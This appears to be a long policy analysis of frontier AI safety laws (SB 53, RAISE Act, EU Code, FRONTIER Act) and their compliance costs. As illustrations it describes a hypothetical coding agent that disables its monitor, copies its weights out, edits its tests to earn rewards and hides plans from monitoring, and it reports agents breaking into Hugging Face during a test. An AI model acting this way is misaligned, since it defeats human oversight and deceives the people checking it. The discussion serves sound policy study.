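To tell careful developers from hasty ones, the insurer would also need much the same tests and access to models that regulators now ask for. It has few past claims on which to base a premium. Its promise to pay would be worth little more than the developer's if a loss were large enough to bankrupt them both.

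## The case that the rules cost more than they protect

Critics of binding duties mostly accept that a misaligned model could hurt people, but they argue that the burden on developers, and on everyone who would use the models, outweighs the gain in safety. In the two-developer game, a duty that cost each developer 10 had to remove about a tenth of the accident risk to be worthwhile. A critic can argue that the real rules cost more than that or remove less risk.

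The main critics are the Trump administration, Meta, the trade association CCIA and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". If the critics are right that existing law already covers the harm, or that rules let foreign rivals take the lead, almost any binding domestic requirement is a mistake. Their other complaints, about immature science, paperwork and differing state laws, are mostly arguments against badly designed rules.

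### A young science

Nobody yet knows how to show that a powerful model is aligned, so a law that prescribes a method may prescribe the wrong one. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, made a similar argument against New York's original RAISE Act in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*. The bill required developers to prevent unreasonable risks but didn't specify which safeguards would be sufficient. Ebers wrote that such risks are "largely speculative, diffuse, and unmeasurable" at the time of release.

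He has a point, because the coding agent's developer would have to predict how the agent will behave inside thousands of company networks, using tests that the agent may have recognised as tests. Fixing a method in law could make things worse. Training models on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to find. If a statute required that training, developers would have to continue it, even if it was hiding problems, until the legislature amended the statute.

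This would be a good reason not to legislate if the laws fixed methods and changed more slowly than the science, but American and European lawmakers mostly avoided that. Lawfare describes SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as flexible laws that require a published plan and reasonable conduct but no particular safety measure. SB 1047 was less flexible than that, because it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The newer state laws left that rule out. The EU put four broad duties in the AI Act and left the details to a code, which officials can revise without amending the Act. CSIS attributes that choice to the newness of the technology. The Code calls for "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so the standard changes as research advances. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence that later rules will need. Without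 a duty to disclose, lawmakers who waited for the science to mature would have to rely on whatever developers chose to publish.

Flexible rules can be too vague, though, an objection Ebers raised to the New York bill. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement on the final Code, made the opposite complaint, calling the Code's safety measures "overly prescriptive". Each may be right, but a critic who rejects general duties as vague and detailed ones as rigid leaves very little that a law could require. A general duty with an optional, detailed code addresses much of both complaints. Ebers himself supports some baseline duties for developers, including adversarial testing.

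Outside checks are more open to this criticism. CCIA wrote that compulsory independent audits would add inflexible costs "without increasing safety". Its head, Matt Schruers, said at the panel Keith reported on that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and against which standards. Defining these is a serious problem for the FRONTIER Act's verification organisations, which would have to decide whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level. It is a much smaller problem for an audit of whether a company kept its promises, because an auditor doesn't need to know how to align a model to find out whether the coding agent's developer ran a promised test.

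Some critics would regulate the uses of AI rather than the models. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares models to electric motors, which would be nearly useless if a law limited their inherent risk. Regulating uses works for many harms, because a bank that uses a chatbot to assess loans knows more about lending than the chatbot's developer does, but it doesn't work for loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so there was no application to regulate.

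### Why Meta refused the Code

In July 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice because it created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). He predicted that the Code would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU’s AI Code of Practice*, 2025). He had some support in Europe, where the heads of 46 large companies had just asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act (PYMNTS, *Meta Rejects European Commission’s AI Code of Practice, Citing ‘Overreach’*).

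The complaint about scope is partly right. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models but lets them do it themselves, while the final Code requires them to seek an external evaluation in most cases (DLA Piper, 2025). CCIA Europe also objected to this. Yet three months later CCIA argued against audits in New York on the ground that the Code lets companies use internal assessments instead. The Code allows this only in exceptional cases, and the argument is hard to reconcile with the association's earlier objection. Overreach also matters less in a voluntary document, because a company that dislikes the external evaluations can decline to sign, as Meta did.

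Legal uncertainty is a weaker reason for refusing to sign the Code, since refusing probably increases it. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies outside the Code must rely on gap analyses, independent evaluations and extensive documentation, and may face more scrutiny. CCIA Europe, however, claimed that signatories are worse off than companies that stay out. That would be true if the AI Office accepted cheaper proof of compliance than the Code requires.

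Meta avoided the Code's copyright chapter, which CCIA Europe said had become worse during drafting. xAI apparently signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that copyright rather than alignment was the obstacle for some companies.

### Reports and scarce researchers

Few people can test a model for misalignment, and writing reports takes them away from research. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, made this complaint about an early draft of the Code. It said the reporting demands "tie up valuable resources" that companies need for "core safety and business". It also warned that the draft's performance indicators would distract from real safety, presumably because staff would work to improve the indicators.

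Suppose a laboratory has 50 alignment researchers and the reports take a tenth of their time. If the law has no other effect, alignment research loses the equivalent of five people. But if the law also makes the laboratory move eight engineers from product work to run evaluations it would have skipped, alignment work has a net gain of three people. The diversion argument therefore holds only if the reports take up researchers' time, companies don't replace that time, and the work the law requires is worth less than the research it displaces. The lobbying paper gives no figures for any of these conditions.

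Some of the required work is alignment work anyway, such as searching for ways a model could evade oversight. Writing up the results should take less time than finding them. The Carnegie Endowment noted that leading companies already published some of the information that the state bills would require. The laws also overlap, so a developer can adapt one safety framework for the EU, California and New York. Even CCIA Europe acknowledged that the final Code had streamlined the safety measures.

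The shortage is more worrying for the field as a whole, because one laboratory can hire more specialists but the total number grows slowly. The AI Office, the auditors in Illinois and any federal verification organisations would all recruit people with the same skills, some of them from the laboratories' alignment teams. That is a good reason to keep reports short, let compliance staff write what they can and introduce outside checks gradually, but not to drop the duty to evaluate, since a company could use the time its researchers saved to finish its next model sooner.

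### Differing laws

Omaar (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, praised much of SB 53, including its incident reports and whistleblower protection, but objected that a state had passed it. She thought the same provisions could have been real progress in a federal law. She expected other states to imitate the idea without copying the details, as they had with privacy law, so that companies would repeat the same compliance work in slightly different forms. President Trump likewise warned of "50 different regulatory regimes" in his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

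CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast. Some state rules conflict with each other. Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do it.

However, few of those laws concern the training of frontier models, and the ones that do have become more alike. CSIS compared six state bills, the EU's Code and two voluntary schemes. All nine frameworks share four duties: adopting a safety framework, publishing at least part of it, assessing the model's risks and reducing them.

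New York is a useful test of Omaar's prediction. When she wrote, the RAISE Act applied to harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, compared with more than 50 in California, and its deadlines and fines also differed. In March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that copied most of the details of California's law and, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, brought New York's "neatly into alignment with California".

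Some of the remaining differences cost more than others. When deadlines differ, a company can send its incident report everywhere by the earliest one. Different definitions of an incident cost more, because lawyers have to classify each event several times. The EU also covers more risks than the states do, such as large-scale manipulation, so developers that sell there need extra evaluations. But those evaluations add protection, as will Illinois's audits, which should also benefit people in other states who use the same models. The patchwork argument succeeds against the frontier laws only if there are significant differences that are costly and protect nobody, and so far the clear examples are minor.

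Omaar also feared that SB 53 would make a federal compromise harder, because Republicans would position themselves against it. Within a year, a Republican was co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which borrows heavily from the states. Congress hasn't passed it, so she may still be right that a compromise would be harder to reach.

In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer reminded Congress that it had overridden state rules before, in aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety. In all three, though, a federal agency sets safety rules. The White House wants to stop states from regulating AI development, but it also asks Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. That would leave the work to existing agencies and to standards written by industry. A patchwork of state rules is a reason to have one rule instead of many, but it doesn't determine how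 strict that rule should be.

### The lead over foreign developers

*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) sets out ITIF's argument that the Act puts American AI companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the EU's compute threshold, seven are American and only one is European. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03%. ITIF concludes that American companies bear most of the Act's costs, while Chinese companies can spend the money they would have spent on compliance on research instead, and expand in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

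OpenAI made a related argument about delay when it warned California lawmakers that they could create the "CEQA of AI innovation" (Albergotti, 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*). CEQA is a state environmental law that critics blame for slowing home construction.

Nagrath overstates the cost of alignment duties. Much of the burden she describes comes from the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as medical and police software. The maximum fine she cites, 7% of worldwide turnover, also comes from another part of the Act, and the limit for general-purpose models is 3%. Her objection that fines depend on total turnover is stronger, because a company like Microsoft earns only a small share of its revenue from AI.

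The best reply is in her own article, which explains that the Act binds any provider in the world whose models reach users in the EU. A Chinese developer can avoid the Act only by staying out of the European market. Ebers says the same of New York's law, which applies to any model available to the state's residents. Neither law gives foreign developers an advantage over domestic ones in the market it covers.

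The rules could still give some developers an advantage outside Europe. An American company that tests its model for sale in Europe will usually sell the same model in Brazil, where it may compete with a Chinese company that never paid for such tests. This would change who leads only if the tests cost a lot compared with what developers spend on research, or if they delayed the next model.

A delay before release doesn't necessarily do that. Suppose an American developer is eight months ahead of a Chinese one and spends an extra month testing each model before release. Its products reach customers seven months ahead instead of eight. The lead doesn't shrink further with each new model, because some engineers can train the next one while others test the last. But if the law also made the company wait a month before using each model internally, and it needed each model to help build the next,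 it would lose a month every generation and its lead would be gone after eight. Critics therefore have more reason to fear limits on internal use than tests before release. This is awkward for supporters of the rules, because a misaligned model could do some of the most serious damage during internal use.

The value of a lead also depends on keeping it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies, and suggests that Congress could require the companies to fix this before they train more powerful models. He offers no proof of theft. But a rival with stolen weights would catch up at once, however fast the American company had worked. A binding security duty might therefore protect the lead better than an exemption from testing.

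Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. His plan relied on coordination across the industry and between countries, which is consistent with the three-developer game, where a law that bound only two of the three lost them business. Competition from abroad is a real objection to any rule that binds only one country's developers, however well it is written. The objection is much weaker when the rule covers everyone who sells in a large market. Little of it would remain if China imposed similar duties, but China's present standard doesn't test for loss of control.

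### Existing law

Critics argue that courts and existing regulators can deal with AI as they deal with other products. Fraud is illegal whether or not the swindler uses a chatbot, and a company whose careless work injures someone can be sued for negligence. Under the White House's recommendations, which follow this approach, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and existing federal agencies would oversee AI in their own fields.

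The approach works best for harm to an identifiable person. Colorado's original AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Mondaq's *The Regulatory Tide Goes Out* describes a state working group's March 2026 proposal to drop that duty and rely on existing civil rights and consumer law, along with rights to notice and human review. Someone who loses a job because of a biased system may already have a claim under those laws, so the special duty may have added less protection than it seemed to.

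Misalignment often gives nobody grounds to sue. If the coding agent switches off its monitor and copies its weights to an outside server without harming anyone, there is probably no victim to bring a case. Fraud also generally requires a person who meant to deceive, and nobody at OpenAI had to intend the attack on Hugging Face for it to happen. Negligence doesn't require intent, but by the time a court decides a case, the harm has happened, and the developer may be unable to pay for it.

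A negligence claim also depends on what a reasonably careful developer would have done. Critics who say that the science is too young for lawmakers to define proper safeguards can't easily expect a jury to define them after an accident. The new rules make existing law more useful here, because published safety frameworks and codes of practice would show a court what developers thought they should do.

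Those who want to rely on existing law should also object to part of the White House's plan. It would stop states from penalising developers for "a third party’s unlawful conduct involving their models". If a criminal used the coding agent to rob a bank, a state might be unable to punish the developer, even one that had ignored clear warnings. The exemption wouldn't seem to cover an agent that robbed the bank without being told to, but lawyers could argue for years over which had happened.

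Britain relies on existing regulators for each sector and on voluntary tests by its AI Security Institute. Anthropic recently chose not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, the first time this had happened with a major model. Without specific duties on developers, the institute had no power to require the test. OpenAI has since suggested that Britain replace its sector-by-sector approach with rules written for AI.

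## The case that present rules ask too little

A third group of critics agrees that developers should have binding duties but thinks present laws regulate a developer's documents more than its models. Under SB 53, for example, the coding agent's developer chooses which test result would make it hold back the agent, then designs the test, runs it and reports the result itself.

### Limits that developers set themselves

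Developers can also change their own safety limits. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to stop work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. SB 53 allows such changes as long as the company publishes them.

Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside this voluntary policy. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". Having two documents fits the incentive that SB 53 creates to promise little in the one the state can enforce, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic breaks its promises.

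The November 2026 open letter to the European Council contains a related complaint about self-declarations in the EU. Uuk reports that its supporters included two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want officials to be able to check how much computation a developer used, which can decide whether the strictest rules apply. A company that used 2 × 10^25 operations but declared 9 × 10^24 would appear to fall below the threshold for systemic risk. The letter is a mild version of the case for stronger rules, because most of its requests are for the EU to enforce existing law.

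American safety groups wanted more from the June 2026 federal draft, which let large developers choose their own thresholds for judging catastrophic risk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, partly addresses the complaint about thresholds by letting a federal official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

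Defenders of disclosure laws see them as a first step that will give lawmakers the evidence for stricter ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, once made this argument. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replied that he also expected "powerful AI" within one or two years, which would leave little time to collect the evidence and then pass a law. By June 2026 he wanted mandatory tests for several risks, including loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His proposals have since become stricter.

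### Evaluators inside the company

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every frontier developer engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, much as some banking supervisors work inside banks. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its training methods as well as its finished models.

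An evaluator embedded in the company could find problems that an ordinary outside test would miss. Someone who tests only the finished coding agent may never see it misbehave, because the agent may recognise that it is being tested. An embedded evaluator could read the training records and discover that the agent had earned thousands of rewards by editing the tests that checked its code. They could also find out whether the company ran a promised test once, or ran it five times and reported only the best result.

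Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic committed to the idea immediately and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. In October, Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR reported a month later that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A regulator would want to know this, but the laws in force don't clearly require a company to disclose it.

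Outsiders still can't check the finding. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* points out that METR used nonpublic data and Anthropic's own measure of capability. According to thezvi, evaluators have also had less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A law could give evaluators a right to see what they need and punish them for leaking it.

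Embedded evaluators may also depend on the companies they judge. In the autumn Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft bill that would have let companies pay their own evaluators, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it. An evaluator who hopes to renew a contract has a reason to be lenient. A government could instead collect a fee from every developer and assign the evaluators itself. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though evaluators might still hope to work for the company later.

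### A waiting period between models

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security work during those 14 days.

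An example with invented numbers shows the effect of making a company wait before it uses a new model. Suppose the company needs 180 days to build the first successor to its current model, and each new model doubles the speed of research once the company may use it. During a wait, the company keeps using its older models.

| Waiting period | Second successor ready | Third successor ready | Fourth successor ready |
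|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 270 | Day 315 | Day 338 |
| 14 days | Day 277 | Day 329 | Day 359 |
| 60 days | Day 300 | Day 375 | Day 420 |
| 90 days | Day 315 | Day 405 | Day 450 |

A 60-day wait delays the fourth successor by nearly three months, but the gap between models still shrinks from 120 days to 75 and then to 45, because even the older models are getting faster. This supports a criticism by Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, who said the plan would let the industry "get dangerously close to the line" of full recursive self-improvement (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

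The wait is probably more useful as time for testing. A 60-day wait, unlike a 14-day one, would give evaluators the 20 business days that the EU's Code suggests for most evaluations, so they could finish before the model influenced its successor.

Lawmakers would also have to define the terms carefully. A company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them "significant" alone. If a law copied Anthropic's exemption for safety work, officials would have to decide what counts as safety. Training the coding agent to stop cheating on its tests, for example, is alignment work that also makes it better at programming.

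### Safety cases and thresholds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Other industries where failures can be deadly already use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally as thorough as a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward, as with the coding agent).

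The company might argue that the coding agent's next month of training is safe because the agent can't reach the internet and a monitor would catch any attempt to escape. It would support the first claim with tests in which other models tried to break out, and the second with figures on how often the monitor caught planned violations. If the agent stopped revealing its plans in its chain of thought, the second claim would weaken, and the company would have to repair the argument or stop training.

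The EU's Code already requires a company to explain why it considers a model's risk acceptable, but the report isn't due until the model's release. A safety case would bring that work forward into training, when serious harm can begin, as the Hugging Face attack showed. A law that required a regulator's approval would also move the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer, who would have to show that training was safe before continuing.

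Nobody can yet prove that a model is aligned, and OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI can't easily match the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies heavily on sandboxes and security during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. A duty to write a safety case might therefore lead developers to strengthen containment first, with alignment work becoming more important once people start using the model. OpenAI's own safety bodies oversee its decisions, so its present practice has the same weakness as limits that developers set for themselves.

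No developer could meet a law that demanded proof of alignment, so it would amount to a ban. Opponents of strict duties treat this as a reason to ask for less. Alek Westover and Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, draw the opposite conclusion from the same scientific uncertainty. According to Common Dreams, they think case-by-case approval will fail because nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so companies would carry on "with a stamp of approval". Lawmakers could avoid both problems by asking for evidence that developers can produce now, such as proof of containment, and admitting that it doesn't establish alignment.

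Amodei's fifth principle would block the training or release of models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. OpenAI has proposed something similar, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. It also suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help decide when a model reaches a threshold.

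Both plans need measures of both safety and capability, and perplexity can't show whether a model would evade its monitors. OpenAI left open where the first threshold should be and how a company would pass the check. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, had complained two weeks earlier that "no one knows" what pacing AI development means or how to implement it. The November proposals only partly answer him, because they give a number for the waiting period but not for the thresholds.

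### Who would judge the evidence

All these proposals need someone competent to read the evidence. The industry body that Demis Hassabis proposed, modelled on the securities overseer FINRA, could ease the shortage of specialists by paying salaries closer to a laboratory's than a government's. Altman praised the proposal, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite Better Markets, a financial reform group, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with a government agency behind it.

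*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei about the race but points out that Anthropic is winning it. A company in the lead can benefit from rules that slow everyone down, so its support for a rule doesn't prove that the rule is well designed.

Ramzanali and Lenhart propose a federal agency with the technical and legal expertise to enforce safety testing. Amodei's plan would have the government or licensed outside testers examine models, with power to block their release and their training inside the company. In practice, this would be a licence, because the coding agent's developer would have to pass the tests before it could sell the agent or, in some cases, continue to train it. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is much narrower, because it applies only when a catastrophe is imminent.

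The usual objection is that governments lack the staff, and it is a serious one, since the AI Office has 38 safety specialists. An agency that can't judge a safety case may approve whatever it receives or delay everything. But governments already intervene without such an agency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less transparent and less stable than a statute. The staff shortage is therefore a better reason to build up an agency before giving it the hardest decisions than to go without one.

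### Shutdown switches and a ban

Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a technical way to shut down their AI systems. Crowell & Moring report that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The coding agent's developer would presumably need to know everywhere the agent was running and be able to cut off its access to computers and passwords. A shutdown capability is easier to inspect than alignment, because an official can ask for a demonstration. But the developer couldn't shut down a copy of the agent on somebody else's server, so the requirement would work only if the model's weights were also well secured.

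Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much stricter rules. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill against models capable of recursive self-improvement, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards.

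The effect of the Sanders and Casar bill would depend on its definition of superintelligence. The criteria include a model's ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If one criterion were enough, the ban might cover existing models, since Anthropic's models speed up its research and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If a model had to meet every criterion, a developer could comply by ensuring that people could always switch the model off. That would give developers a strong incentive to work on corrigibility, but it would also permit some very dangerous models.

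Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The critic thezvi says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that bound every country. If Amodei's only objection were foreign competition, a verified international pause would remove it.

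In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that even domestic limits would slow China somewhat, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced. This effect reduces the disadvantage of acting alone, but not against a rival that can make the same advances itself.

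## How much compliance costs

Published estimates of what AI rules cost range from less than 0.1% to 17% of the investment in a model. The trade association CCIA claims that overriding state AI laws would save the American government $600 billion. These figures differ so much mainly because they measure different things. Only the lowest comes from an estimate of what developers of frontier models would pay to comply, and it leaves out delay, which is probably one of their largest costs.

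### A forecast from 2023

The low figure comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society is one of the three advocacy groups that urged EU leaders in November 2026 to follow up the Commission's questions with fines if necessary. It published the analysis during the final negotiations on the AI Act and concluded that the EU could impose stricter duties than those under discussion without hindering innovation. To avoid understating the cost, it based its estimate on the European Parliament's draft Article 28b, the most demanding version being considered.

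The group calls its figures "back-of-the-envelope calculations" and shows how it reached them.

| | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by the developer's own staff | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Evaluation by outsiders | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total cost of compliance | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
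| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €1,992.5 million |
| Compliance as a share of all spending on the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

For the developer's own testing, the group assumed five extra people: three operations and legal officers at €200,000 a year and two researchers at €424,906, the highest salary it found in an Anthropic job advertisement. They would spend three months on the smaller model. The group added a third to that time for every tenfold increase in computation, so the larger model would take a little over five months.

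An outside evaluation of the smaller model lasts a month and costs about €92,000. Experts charge $3,000 a day for ten days' work, the evaluator charges a flat fee of €30,000, and the developer lends the equivalent of one and a half staff. The group expected one such model in ten to fail and need a second evaluation, which raises the average to €101,162. For the larger model, it assumed an evaluation takes three months and nine models in ten fail the first time.

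Of the remaining €360,000, €30,000 pays for technical documents and €330,000 for a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to make sure it complies.

The share falls so steeply because, under these assumptions, compliance costs 72% more for the larger model than for the smaller one, while the investment is 33 times as large.

The investment figures are also on the high side, because the group counted the full purchase price of chips that a company can use to train several models. If a developer spread the cost of its hardware over four models of 10^26 operations, the investment in each would fall from about €2 billion to €536 million. Compliance would then cost 0.26% of the investment instead of 0.07%, which is still very little. The conclusion depends much more on the size of the team.

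### Whether five people are enough

Only two of the five are researchers, so even the larger model gets less than 11 months of research work. The EU's Code of Practice names four risks that signatories must always examine, which leaves under three months for each. For the risk that people lose control of the model, the researchers would have to use that time to write scenarios, build tests for them, check whether the model was deliberately underperforming and repeat the tests after adding safeguards.

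The Future Society's estimate of five people for a few months is probably too low. It predates the Code, and CSET judged that the final Code goes far beyond industry practice. The Code also calls for monitoring after release and a report updated every six months. The estimate is reasonable in counting only the extra cost, since the five would join the testers a company already employs.

If compliance instead took 100 extra people a full year, with the same mix of jobs, they would cost €29 million at an average salary of about €290,000. That is 45 times what the group allowed for the larger model.

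| Operations used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance share with The Future Society's team | Compliance share with 100 people for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €60.7 million | 1.34% | 33% |
| 10^25 | €234.5 million | 0.42% | 11% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (OpenAI's GPT-4) | €456.5 million | 0.22% | 6% |
| 10^26 | €1,992.5 million | 0.07% | 1.5% |

The group's conclusion still holds for a frontier model, because a team 20 times as large, working more than twice as long, adds only 1.5%. The Act presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 operations, so the 33% for the smallest model isn't a realistic cost of the EU's safety duties. Just above that threshold, a cost of 11% would be a burden, but a developer with one model of that size probably wouldn't hire 100 people to assess it. A larger developer could share the team among several models.

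The 0.07% estimate covers only the salaries of people doing evaluations and paperwork, so it leaves out two costs even if the team is bigger. The first is the computing power that the tests use, which could be expensive for an agent that works for hours at a time. The second is the work of making a model safer. The draft article, which never became law, would have required developers to build in corrigibility. The group left this out partly because companies already do some safety work, such as training their models to filter harmful speech, but making an agent accept that people may switch it off goes well beyond that.

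### The figures of €400,000 and 17%

Some academic papers give higher estimates. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) write in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that bringing some "AI systems and models" into compliance with the EU Act could cost as much as €400,000, and that the Act could add up to 17% to the development costs of the projects it affects. A reader could easily conclude that the Act adds 17% to the cost of a frontier model.

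Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, attribute the 17% estimate to a 2021 publication by Laurer and colleagues. The European Parliament added its article on foundation models two years later, so the estimate can't include the duties that now apply to these models.

The Future Society took its €360,000 for documents and quality management from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, in which officials estimated the cost of the rules for high-risk applications, such as software that makes decisions about employment or medical care. It states that the figures are for a high-risk system built on top of a model. The €400,000 figure probably has a similar origin, because it is close to €360,000 and Marino and Lane apply it only to "some types of AI systems".

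Neither the 17% figure nor the €400,000 figure suits a frontier model. For the €2 billion model in The Future Society's analysis, 17% would be €339 million, nearly 850 times as much as €400,000, which would be 0.02%. The two figures match for a project of about €2.4 million, a plausible budget for a single business application.

Even there, both figures are maximums. A bank that already tests and documents its loan software would pay less, because it has done part of the work.

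The Future Society's own estimate has a similar weakness. The organization reused the €360,000 figure for general-purpose models, reasoning that these models are more complex than a single application but that the draft's documentation duties were lighter. That figure makes up 44% of its estimated total for the smaller model and a quarter for the larger one.

Paperwork may also become cheaper. Marino and Lane propose software that would continuously check an AI system against the law and repair what it found, for example by retraining a biased model. They describe design goals and a way to measure progress, but not a finished product. Such software could plausibly keep documents up to date or find errors in a dataset. It would help much less with loss of control, because a program can't check whether a model is aligned until somebody knows how to test for it. Marino and Lane warn that wrongly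 finding a system compliant would be especially harmful.

### The $600 billion saving from preemption

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), written by the association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that the federal government would gain $600 billion by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. That total is $561 billion in extra tax revenue plus $39 billion in savings on purchases.

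The smaller sum, $39 billion, is 3% of the roughly $1.3 trillion that the government will pay consultants, accountants and similar firms over ten years. Wagener takes a survey result that AI makes workers 15% more productive, assumes that uniform rules would increase AI use by 20%, and multiplies the two to get a productivity gain of 3%. He doesn't base the 20% on any evidence about state laws.

The tax estimate starts from a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035. Wagener assumes the gain grows each year to $659 billion, for a total of about $3.2 trillion over the decade. The federal government usually collects 17.3% of output in tax, so it would collect $561 billion of that total.

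This calculation credits preemption with all of the growth that Penn Wharton expects from AI. It would be correct only if AI added nothing to the American economy before 2036 unless Congress overrode the states. Wagener writes only that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten-year period. Applying his 20% to both halves of the estimate would be more consistent. If AI use and the resulting growth are 20% higher with preemption than without, preemption accounts for a sixth of the total. The extra tax would then be about $94 billion instead of $561 billion, and that figure still relies on the unsupported 20%.

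Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same author, had put the benefit at up to $269 billion. The later figure is more than twice as high because Wagener changed how he projected the gain, not because he found that state laws were more harmful than he had thought. In May he used a Goldman Sachs forecast and counted the same gain of $120 billion in each of ten years. In November he used Penn Wharton's forecast and let the gain build up. He also lowered his assumption about AI's productivity effect from 25% to 15%, which cut the saving on purchases from $65 billion to $39 billion. Broadband Breakfast points out that the $600 billion rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, not on an independent estimate.

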